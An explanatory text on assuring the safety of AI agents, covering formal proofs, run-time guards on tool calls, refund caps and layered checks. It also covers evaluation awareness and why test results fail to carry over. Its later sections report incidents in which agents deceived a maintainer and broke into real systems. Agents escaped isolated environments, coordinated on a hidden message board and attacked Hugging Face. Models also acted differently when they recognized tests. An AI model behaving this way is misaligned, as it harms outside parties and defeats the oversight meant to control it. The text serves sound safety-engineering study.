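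## Limiting behaviour by proof and by run-time enforcement

Engineers can try to make a certain harm impossible instead of estimating how often an agent causes it. They can prove that the agent's model never breaks a rule, or they can surround the model with simpler software that blocks any action that would break the rule. So far, proofs have worked only for fairly simple learned components. Blocking can work for a model of any size, but only against harms that engineers can express as a rule and the software can recognize in time.

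### What a formal proof needs

A formal proof about a learned system needs a mathematical model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification, which states precisely what must always be true. The proof shows that the system satisfies the specification in every situation the environment model allows, whereas testing covers only some of those situations.

The system model is the easy part for a neural network, because the network is already a formula with known numbers in it. A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, takes a range of inputs and calculates bounds on the possible outputs. Suppose a tiny network takes a number *x* between 0.9 and 1.1, calculates *h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*), and outputs *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. Since *h*₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and *h*₂ between 0.9 and 1.1, a verifier that tracks only these ranges calculates that *y* lies between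 0.7 and 1.3. This proves that *y* is always above 0.5. The verifier can't prove from these ranges that *y* is always above 0.8, which is also true because *y* equals *x* for these inputs.

The verifier can get an exact answer by splitting each "max" into two cases, one where the result is zero and one where it isn't. But *n* such units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so 50 units can have about 10¹⁵. Practical verifiers therefore split cases only where the ranges are too loose. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) likewise says that formal methods are difficult to apply to large systems because the number of possible states explodes.

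A common specification is robustness, meaning that small changes to the input don't change the output much. Image classifiers often lack it, so a small sticker can make them misread a traffic sign. In June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that techniques for guaranteeing robustness had scaled only to relatively simple systems, not to the object detector of a self-driving car. By that assessment, the language models behind today's agents are far too large for these techniques. Robustness is also only a substitute for the accurate perception engineers want, since a network that misreads every stop sign in the same way is still robust.

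The environment model can be harder to write than the system model. To prove that NASA's taxiing aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline, engineers would need a mathematical description of how the runway looks to the camera from every position, in every kind of light and weather. For the refund agent, they would need to describe everything a passenger might write.

A specification can refer only to things that the models represent. "No refund exceeds the fare" can be specified because both amounts are numbers in the airline's records. "Do no harm" would need a variable for harm and a rule for calculating its value in every situation. The agent might correctly refuse a refund to a passenger who can't afford another ticket. Whether this harms her depends on her circumstances and on an ethical judgement, and neither is in the booking database. Engineers therefore have to replace "do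 no harm" with a list of narrower rules, and the proof covers only those rules.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees about the behaviour of a much wider range of AI systems. The UK's research agency ARIA runs an associated programme called Safeguarded AI.

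Bloomfield and Rushby say that most AI safety frameworks offer only weak forms of assurance, but they treat the proposal as an exception. They object that it covers three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the result. It leaves out hazard analysis, the check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone steps. For example, the airline could correctly prove that no refund exceeds the fare and still overlook the risk that the agent cancels a passenger's seat by mistake.

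Bloomfield and Rushby allow that the missing steps may be implicit. Supporters could also fairly reply that engineers arrive at the specification through hazard analysis, though this leaves much of the difficulty outside the proof. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby still called such proposals speculative. Some of the same elements have since appeared in narrower tools for software agents, which prove properties of a check placed around the model, not of the model itself.

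### A guard around an unproved component

Engineers can avoid having to prove anything about a learned component's decisions by using run-time assurance, in which a simpler mechanism checks the system while it works. A standard design is the Simplex architecture. Take Bloomfield and Rushby's example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace:

1. The untrusted controller is the AI that flies the aircraft.
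2. The monitor is a conventional navigation system that measures the aircraft's position.
3. The trusted fallback is a conventional guidance system that can turn the aircraft back.
4. The switching rule determines when the fallback takes over from the AI.

The rule has to leave the fallback enough room. Suppose the aircraft flies at no more than 20 metres per second, the monitor checks its position every half second, and the fallback needs half a second to take control. The aircraft can cover 10 metres between checks and 10 metres during the handover. If the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres and the aircraft needs 60 metres to turn away from the boundary, the handover must start whenever the measured distance to the boundary is 85 metres or less.

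The general proof works by induction. Let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft inside the permitted airspace. The rule leaves the AI in control only if none of its possible commands would take the aircraft out of *R* before the fallback can act. An aircraft that starts in *R* is therefore still in *R* at the next check and every check after that. The proof would hold even if the AI chose its commands at random.

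| Part | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Its commands can't bypass the switch or push the aircraft beyond its assumed top speed |
| Monitor | It measures the position on time and to within 5 metres |
| Trusted fallback | It keeps the aircraft inside the airspace from every state in *R* |
| Switching rule | It always acts before the aircraft can leave *R* |

The guard prevents the aircraft from making full use of the last 85 metres of its airspace. Guards can also raise false alarms or introduce new hazards.

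A larger limitation is that the monitor must recognize danger without relying on the kind of component it monitors. This is easy when checking an aircraft's position but difficult for a car in traffic. A conventional sensor can trigger the brakes when something is directly ahead, but accidents take many forms. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. A monitor that also has to recognize pedestrians and predict their movements will probably need machine learning, and would then need assurance itself.

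### Guarding an agent's tool calls

Software agents can be easier to guard than cars, because many of the facts a guard needs are already in a database. The language model is the untrusted controller, and software between the model and its tools is the monitor. The fallback is usually to refuse the call or hand the task to a person. Refusing isn't always safe, as in the earlier example of the hospital's gloves.

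The first control is least privilege, giving the agent only the access it needs. The airline did this when it restricted the lookup tool to one passenger's booking. For the remaining tools, a policy check can compare each call with written rules before the call runs. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives further examples, such as lists of permitted resources, limits on the number of tool calls and user approval for privileged tools. Engineers can also make actions reversible, for instance by holding a cancelled seat for 24 hours before selling it again.

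A policy check can itself be the subject of a proof. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote policies in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Their software, LeanGuard, allows a tool call only if

(at least one permission applies) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no rule produces an error).

The requirements can refer to past events, such as whether the agent read a booking before trying to change it. Missing information causes an error, so the software refuses the call. Sankar and colleagues proved that the software allows a call only if the written policy allows it.

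This guarantee depends on three conditions that the proof doesn't cover. The written policy must match what the company intends, the facts from the database must be correct, and every call that matters must pass through the check. The last condition is easier to meet for a refund agent with three tools than for a coding agent that can run programs, because a program may change a file without calling the file tool. For this reason, *ActPlane* (2026) moves enforcement into the operating system. On its own benchmark, it detected 77.2% of violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three systems that checked tool calls.

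### What a refund cap guarantees

The airline's payment service can put a hard cap on each refund and another on the day's total. If *c* is the cap on one refund, *D* is the cap on the total and the agent issues *n* refunds that day, then

loss in a day ≤ the smaller of *n* × *c* and *D*,

whatever the model does.

The caps have to leave room for genuine refunds, which can make them very loose. The airline receives about 670 requests a day. If genuine refunds average £100, they come to about £67,000 a day, and the airline might set the daily cap at £80,000. A cap of £300 on each refund would add little on a normal day, because it would still allow 670 refunds totalling £201,000. The daily cap would prevent an unlimited loss, but it wouldn't show that refunds of the wrong amount cost at most £4,000 a month.

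A cap on the part of the refund that depends on the model's choice of reason works better. Suppose a passenger who is ill receives on average £80 more than one who has changed plans, and illness is the only reason that pays extra. The payment service could let the agent approve at most £125 of this extra money a day and send all other illness claims to a clerk. The agent could then overpay by at most £3,875 in a 31-day month. If 5% of passengers claim to be ill, the clerk would get about 32 claims a day, which would take a little over an hour and a half at three minutes each. The clerk's own mistakes would add to the loss.

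The payment service must also count refunds that it has started but not finished. Otherwise, ten simultaneous chats could each check the day's allowance before any refund is deducted, and all ten refunds would go through. Sankar and colleagues deal with this by recording a reservation before a tool runs. If the software can't determine whether the call succeeded, it keeps the reservation and doesn't restore any allowance the call used.

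The caps do not stop the agent from denying an ill passenger the full fare, giving wrong advice or cancelling the seat of someone who was only asking a question. A fraudster who uses up the allowance can also make honest passengers wait for a clerk.

The airline can prevent many mistaken cancellations by asking the passenger to confirm on a separate screen that shows the flight and the amount. LeanGuard accepts a confirmation only for the exact action shown, and only once. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, however, a language model replaced this screen and sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. A real button would be safer than a model that has to decide whether an ambiguous reply means yes.

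Wrong advice is harder to prevent because the agent can give it without making a tool call. In customer-service and travel tests where the harm was in the agent's written answer, attacks succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

### Results for language-model agents

Writing rules into an agent's instructions reduces violations but doesn't prevent them all. In tests reported in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), it reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of 300 risky cases. With the rules, the rate was 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. A second model can check each call, but the specially trained one in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) still let about 8% of attacks succeed.

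Checks written as ordinary code have done better on the rules they cover. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn a company's written policy into such checks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four by hand. Both teams, like Sankar and colleagues, used τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tests.

| Test | Measure | Without checks | With checks |
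|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, three domains | Forbidden calls that changed data | At least 33 | 0 |
| | Task success | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Data-changing calls that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | Data-changing calls that broke the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | Task success | 29.6% | 42.0% |

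LeanGuard had zero forbidden calls by design, because the same Lean translation of the policy both defines forbidden calls and blocks them. A language model that judged the records against the original policy flagged 9.7% of episodes without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it. Some of the remaining flags were mistaken, and others concerned requirements that nobody had translated into Lean.

LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in total, but not all of them would have caused harm. Of these, 551 were invalid, mostly because telecom agents tried to use tools that belonged to the customer's own device. Another 164 were stopped only by two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's policy.

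The NOMOS airline test recorded three violations in 116 calls, too few for a precise estimate of the violation rate. Even if the calls were independent, the 95% upper limit would be about 6.5%. The agent also made only a third as many data-changing calls as before, so the number of violations fell by a larger proportion than the rate did.

Blocking calls can raise task success, as it did for Reddy and colleagues. The airline tools in τ²-bench carry out forbidden changes instead of rejecting them, and 78% of the unguarded agent's failures produced no error message. When a check refuses the call and gives a reason, the agent can try something else. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on the tasks where a check intervened, with no clear change on the others. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same overall improvement.

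Individual checks varied greatly in quality. One was right all 161 times it intervened and produced most of the improvement, while another was right only 5% of the time. Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if the check crashed. This avoids blocking legitimate work, but a safety case would normally need the call to be blocked.

Rules drafted by a language model need checking before use. In the airline test, only 10 of the 79 rules drafted for NOMOS passed the checks. One draft required the agent to authenticate a customer before using any tool, including the two tools it needed for authentication. NOMOS caught such mistakes by comparing each rule with the tools' descriptions, and it replayed the rules on old conversations to find any that would have blocked successful work. In a separate development test, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful conversations.

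The largest drawback of enforcement is that agents complete fewer legitimate tasks. In a test across seven domains, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes to data, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%.

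More precise rules can reduce this cost. On 16 simulated banking tasks, Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent, an earlier system in which a language model writes new rules for each request:

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The sample is too small to show that NOMOS blocks less legitimate work than Progent, and Yu and colleagues were testing their own system. In 8 of the 288 attacks on NOMOS, the agent made the payment the attacker requested but sent it to someone the customer had paid before. The policy allowed the payment, and the customer lost money even though the attacker got nothing.

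Run-time checks written as ordinary code take little computing time. NOMOS checks a call in microseconds, while a version of an earlier system that asked a language model to review each change made the simulated conversations 74% longer on average in running time.

### Three layers and shared failures

A company can combine several checks, but it then has to work out how much safety the combination provides. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a safe agent needs at least three, because the necessary facts become available at different times. They use a robot that visits residents in a care home:

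1. The user layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and the home's policies before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a visit during rest hours.
2. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are within the operational design domain. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
3. The functional layer checks the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

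Each layer guarantees what the next one assumes, which is why the design is called "assume-guarantee".

The claim that three layers are the minimum is partly a matter of definition. Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that makes the checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries, so a counterexample is hard to construct. The refund agent also has no movements to control, so one check just before payment can cover the policy, the booking and the day's total together.

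The probabilities are more useful. Let *U*, *O* and *F* mean that the user, operational and functional layers work, with illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Adding up the doubts, as for the sub-claims of a safety case, guarantees only that P(safe) is at least 0.77. If engineers also know how well each layer works when the earlier ones have worked, they can calculate

P(safe) = P(*U*) × P(*O* | *U*) × P(*F* | *U* and *O*).

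Bensalem and colleagues use 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. Even at that level, about one task in seven would have an unsafe outcome.

The paper is right that neither calculation assumes independence, but its worked example contains two mistakes. One is that it presents another bound as a lower bound when it is an upper bound. This bound adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together, which counts the case where all three fail too many times. In the example it gives 0.830, while the exact formula gives 0.826, so a safety case that used 0.830 as a minimum would overstate the system's safety.

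The second mistake is that two formulas, both supposedly exact, give 0.826 and 0.857 for the same system. The first uses a 2% chance that the user and operational layers fail together. The second uses P(*O* | *U*) = 0.94, which implies a 4.3% chance. The numbers are only illustrative, so the discrepancy doesn't refute the architecture, but it suggests that engineers should estimate all the probabilities from the same set of runs. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to do this. Standard methods assume independent observations, but each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, and one language model may serve several layers.

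Whether shared failures make a system more or less safe depends on what its layers do. The care robot is safe only if all three layers work, because each deals with a different danger. If their failures tend to coincide, more tasks go without any failure, so assuming independence underestimates the robot's safety.

Defence in depth uses several safeguards against the same danger. Assuming that these safeguards fail independently can be dangerously optimistic, as it was for programs written by separate teams. When a single cause defeats several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

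A simple formula allows for this. If each of two safeguards fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of those failures has a cause that disables both, then

P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* = 1% and *β* = 10%, both fail about once in 925 times, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures are independent. Justifying *β* is hard. Testing can't feasibly establish full independence, but Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers may be able to justify modest confidence in it.

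Nuclear plants avoid relying heavily on the independence of their control and protection systems. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the plant if conditions leave that range. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, which engineers assure to a high standard. The other two systems make an expensive emergency shutdown less likely.

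The airline can arrange its safeguards similarly. A second language model could reduce mistakes by reviewing the reason the first one chose, but the two may misread the same messages. The claim about losses depends instead on the cap in the payment service. The cap works without reading the chat, so a persuasive message can't defeat it. But it uses the fare in the booking database, and if that fare is wrong, the cap and the policy checks could all approve the same bad refund.

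## Why test results may not carry over to operation

The airline can cap refunds in its payment service, but it has no such guard against an agent that gives passengers wrong advice, so it has to rely on tests for that. Good test results show that the agent will behave well in use only if four assumptions hold: real requests resemble the test chats, the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it, the system stays the same after the tests, and other agents don't change what the agent does. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on all four.

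### When the tasks are different

Distribution shift is a difference between the tasks used to develop and test a system and the tasks it handles in operation. If only the operational profile changes, as when two-card tickets became more common, the airline can recalculate its error rate. It can't do this for situations the tests didn't cover.

Simulated customers, such as those in τ-bench, are one source of distribution shift. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites one study that found these customers too cooperative and another that found an agent's success depends on which simulator is used. A real airline passenger may forget the booking reference, argue about the fare rules or answer a question that the agent didn't ask.

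The agent's technical surroundings can also change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies agents that work through a computer's command line and looks at changes such as new permissions, software versions and file layouts. It treats a test as only a crude imitation of such a change if the test interferes with just the one command that the tester expects the agent to use. So to find out how its agent copes with a slow booking database, the airline should slow the database down rather than make a single lookup fail.

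Long tasks give an agent more chances to make a harmful mistake. If it makes one in every 1,000 steps on average, and the steps are independent, it will complete 99% of ten-step tasks without a harmful mistake but only 61% of 500-step tasks. Testers could estimate the risk on long tasks from short ones if the rate per step stayed the same, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that agents can behave quite differently on long, difficult tasks.

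The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to act as their developers intend (alignment training) needed that instruction. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. These runs disproved the assumption that alignment training would keep an agent within the exercise however hard the task became. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

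Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the worst run in a simulation. The agent's software periodically summarizes the record of the agent's work. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the agent continue, and separately asked the model what it thought of the attack.

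After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample even after all 16 edits. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of those six, the gap between what they said and what they did was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

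Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they would need details of the training to confirm this. In a safety case, a model's answers about what it should do are therefore weak evidence of what it will do fifty steps into a task.

Hostile inputs in operation differ from those in tests because attackers deliberately look for whatever the testers missed. Attackers can also spread an attack over several messages. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) studies delayed attacks of this kind on agents that look after a simulated crew. If the airline's testers send one hostile message and check only the next reply, they will miss these delayed attacks.

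### When the model can tell that it is a test

Even perfectly representative tasks may give misleading results if the model recognizes that it is being tested and acts differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

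These scores depend partly on the choice of records. All the models that Li and colleagues compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. The question may also prompt a model to look for signs of a test, but a model can distinguish tests from real use without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each of six models.

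Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had access to OpenAI's private data and could compare standard tests with actual ChatGPT conversations. All the figures are for GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The model, shown the record afterwards, calls it a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| While working, the model reasons about how people grade or oversee it | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
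| While working, the model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The airline's test chats could contain similar clues, for example if every passenger is called Jane Smith.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. The better evidence for an effect comes from several studies, cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. In AISI's simulation, which offers weaker evidence, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test.

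An invented example shows how far tests could understate violations in operation. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of the chats it classifies as tests and 1% of those it classifies as real. If it correctly identifies 90% of test chats, the airline will measure a violation rate of 0.19%. If it misclassifies 5% of real chats as tests, the violation rate in operation will be about 0.96%, roughly five times the measured rate.

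The error can also go the other way, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid if it thought somebody could get hurt. AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) says that such a belief may have contributed to some of the unsanctioned actions taken by OpenAI's model. Within a single run, Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another.

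Bad behaviour in a simulation still matters, because models have also mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises that the company ran with an outside partner. The instructions said that the exercises were simulations without internet access, and both companies believed this. But a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and in six runs Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The exercises had relied on a sealed environment to keep a model's mistaken beliefs from hurting anyone.

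The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected it but reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped on its own. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. I think safety cases should follow this rule.

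Testers also can't assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one. In the experiment with the simulated crew, the researchers removed unrealistic details, such as sensor clocks that started at zero. Afterwards, only three of 672 runs included a report that mentioned a simulation, but the models' reasoning suggested more awareness than their reports did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 seldom said it was convinced that it was in a safety test. That is mildly reassuring, but a model may recognize more than it writes down.

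### Tests built from real use

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to do this. Testers can use a real product's system prompts and tools, replay a record of real work and add the test at the end, or run the agent inside the software that customers will use.

Williams and colleagues checked whether a realistic test had predicted how a model behaved after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases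 of GPT-5 models.

These results are the best evidence so far that pre-release tests can predict behaviour in use. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The model rarely identified the simulated conversations as tests, and its rates on all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

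For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. It did better mainly on the rates that changed a lot, which are probably the ones a safety team most wants to know about. The correlation is also high partly because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others.

The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

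The airline could replay its own old chats in this way, but it would need to leave a margin for error. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. If the airline can accept 50 wrong refunds a month, the forecast would need to be ten or lower to allow for a fivefold error.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each step depends on what the tools return. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A judge then tried to pick the real session from a pair containing the real and simulated versions. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the model could use the original code, records of past tool calls and similar help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated sessions then looked real to the judge, but the researchers have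 not yet shown that they predict an agent's failures after release as well as the chat simulation does.

Simulations are still likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

### When the system changes after the tests

A safety case covers one configuration of an agent, and companies keep changing their agents. Even a small edit to the prompt can have side effects. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), additions meant as improvements changed how well models kept to an output format, cited their sources and followed instructions. Some results improved and others got worse. A company that retests only the behaviour it wanted to improve could easily miss a decline in another.

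Behaviour can change substantially without a new model. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during the life of one GPT-5 model than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of the variation during a model's life.

A new model can also invalidate a decision that was reasonable for an older one. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

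A new tool can be combined with each of the agent's existing tools. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs it could use together, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. If the airline tests the new tool only by itself, it leaves those ten pairs untested.

Memory is different because it lets the agent change its own later behavior. Suppose the airline's refund agent can save notes about passengers. One passenger claims that a supervisor promised him a full refund, and the agent saves this as a fact. A week later, it relies on that note in a new chat. Testers who start every chat with an empty memory would never see this mistake, so they need to test sequences of chats too.

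### When there are many agents

If several copies of the refund agent can read the same notes, one copy's mistake becomes a mistake for all of them. A far more serious case of agents influencing one another happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

When OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities, it relied on isolated computing environments to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, away from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around these controls, communicated with one another, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

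*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly took part. Together, the agents did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done even with much more time. Some gave up their chance of completing their own task to gather information for the others.

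The agents also affected each other's judgement. Some refused to take part in an attack on an outside company. One paused because nobody had authorized it to attack, but went ahead when another agent sent it a "GO" message. If testers had examined that agent on its own, they might have recorded the pause as evidence of good behaviour.

Sharing discoveries can also increase the number of agents that escape. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find a way out of its isolated environment. In 1,200 separate runs, there is a 70% chance that at least one agent gets out, and the expected number is about one. If the agents can tell each other what they have found, the chance of at least one escape is still 70%, but hundreds could get out. Testing one agent at a time, however often, wouldn't reveal this.

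Most of the trouble came from tasks the agents couldn't complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The airline's agent will also receive requests it can't fulfil, such as a full refund on a ticket that doesn't allow one, so its tests should include many such requests.

### What incident records can show

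AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or about 0.004%. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, and neither rate applies to a product on sale. AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Anthropic's models also ran without their usual safeguards, and the company doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs had a working internet connection.

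AISI's average also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, in 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, in 35. The other five models had none in 44 attempts. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The formulas for a failure limit therefore don't apply.

Safeguards can greatly reduce such rates. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's claims. If the figure is right, tests without these safeguards can greatly overstate the risk to ordinary users, and a company that weakens the safeguards could raise that risk substantially.

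One well-documented incident report is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. The airline could also use collections of these reports, such as the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, in its hazard analysis by checking whether its own agent has the same tools and permissions as the agent in each report.

A collection can't provide a failure rate unless somebody also knows how often people used the agents and what share of incidents became public. If agents perform *N* tasks, a fraction *p* of tasks lead to an incident and a fraction *r* of incidents get reported, then

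expected number of reports = *N* × *p* × *r*.

Calculating an incident rate from a database requires knowing how many tasks agents performed and what share of incidents was reported. Suppose a database lists 50 incidents from one year. If every incident was reported, the rate is one in 200,000 for 10 million tasks, or one in 20 million for a billion tasks. If only one incident in 100 was reported, the rate for a billion tasks is also one in 200,000. Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons, since reports could double because agents became more dangerous, because twice as many people used them or because journalists took more interest.

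Underreporting is likely to be a problem. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's case hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and the company had yet to reach the third. Entries in incident monitors can also lack detail. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), gives the cause, the months and the number of organizations, but not the number of runs. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish much more, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour.

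Incidents have also led to corrections, though not always at the first opportunity. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, after an outage, the security team closed some of the gaps. This happened to erase the board, which the people in charge of the response didn't know existed. Agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it improved that monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would perform in a different one.

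AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the first alert. It is now adding tighter network controls, monitoring during each run and checks that every task has a permitted solution. The developers also changed some of their policies. Disclosure helped uncover other cases. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI made its incident public, and within another day it had found all three of its own incidents, the earliest from April.

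## Keeping the case valid in operation

Because an agent and the requests it receives can change after testing, the company needs a way to notice when a claim in its safety case is no longer true. Driverless taxi companies have the most complete public record of trying to do this.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement taken in operation, with a threshold that shows whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, sets extensive requirements for these indicators.

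Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless car whose critical claim is that it won't hit pedestrians. A lesser claim might be that it stays at least one metre away from them. Engineers can count breaches of this buffer before the car hits anyone, so the count is a leading indicator. The number of collisions is a lagging indicator, because it measures how well the system has worked so far. If one car breaches the buffer unusually often, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong.

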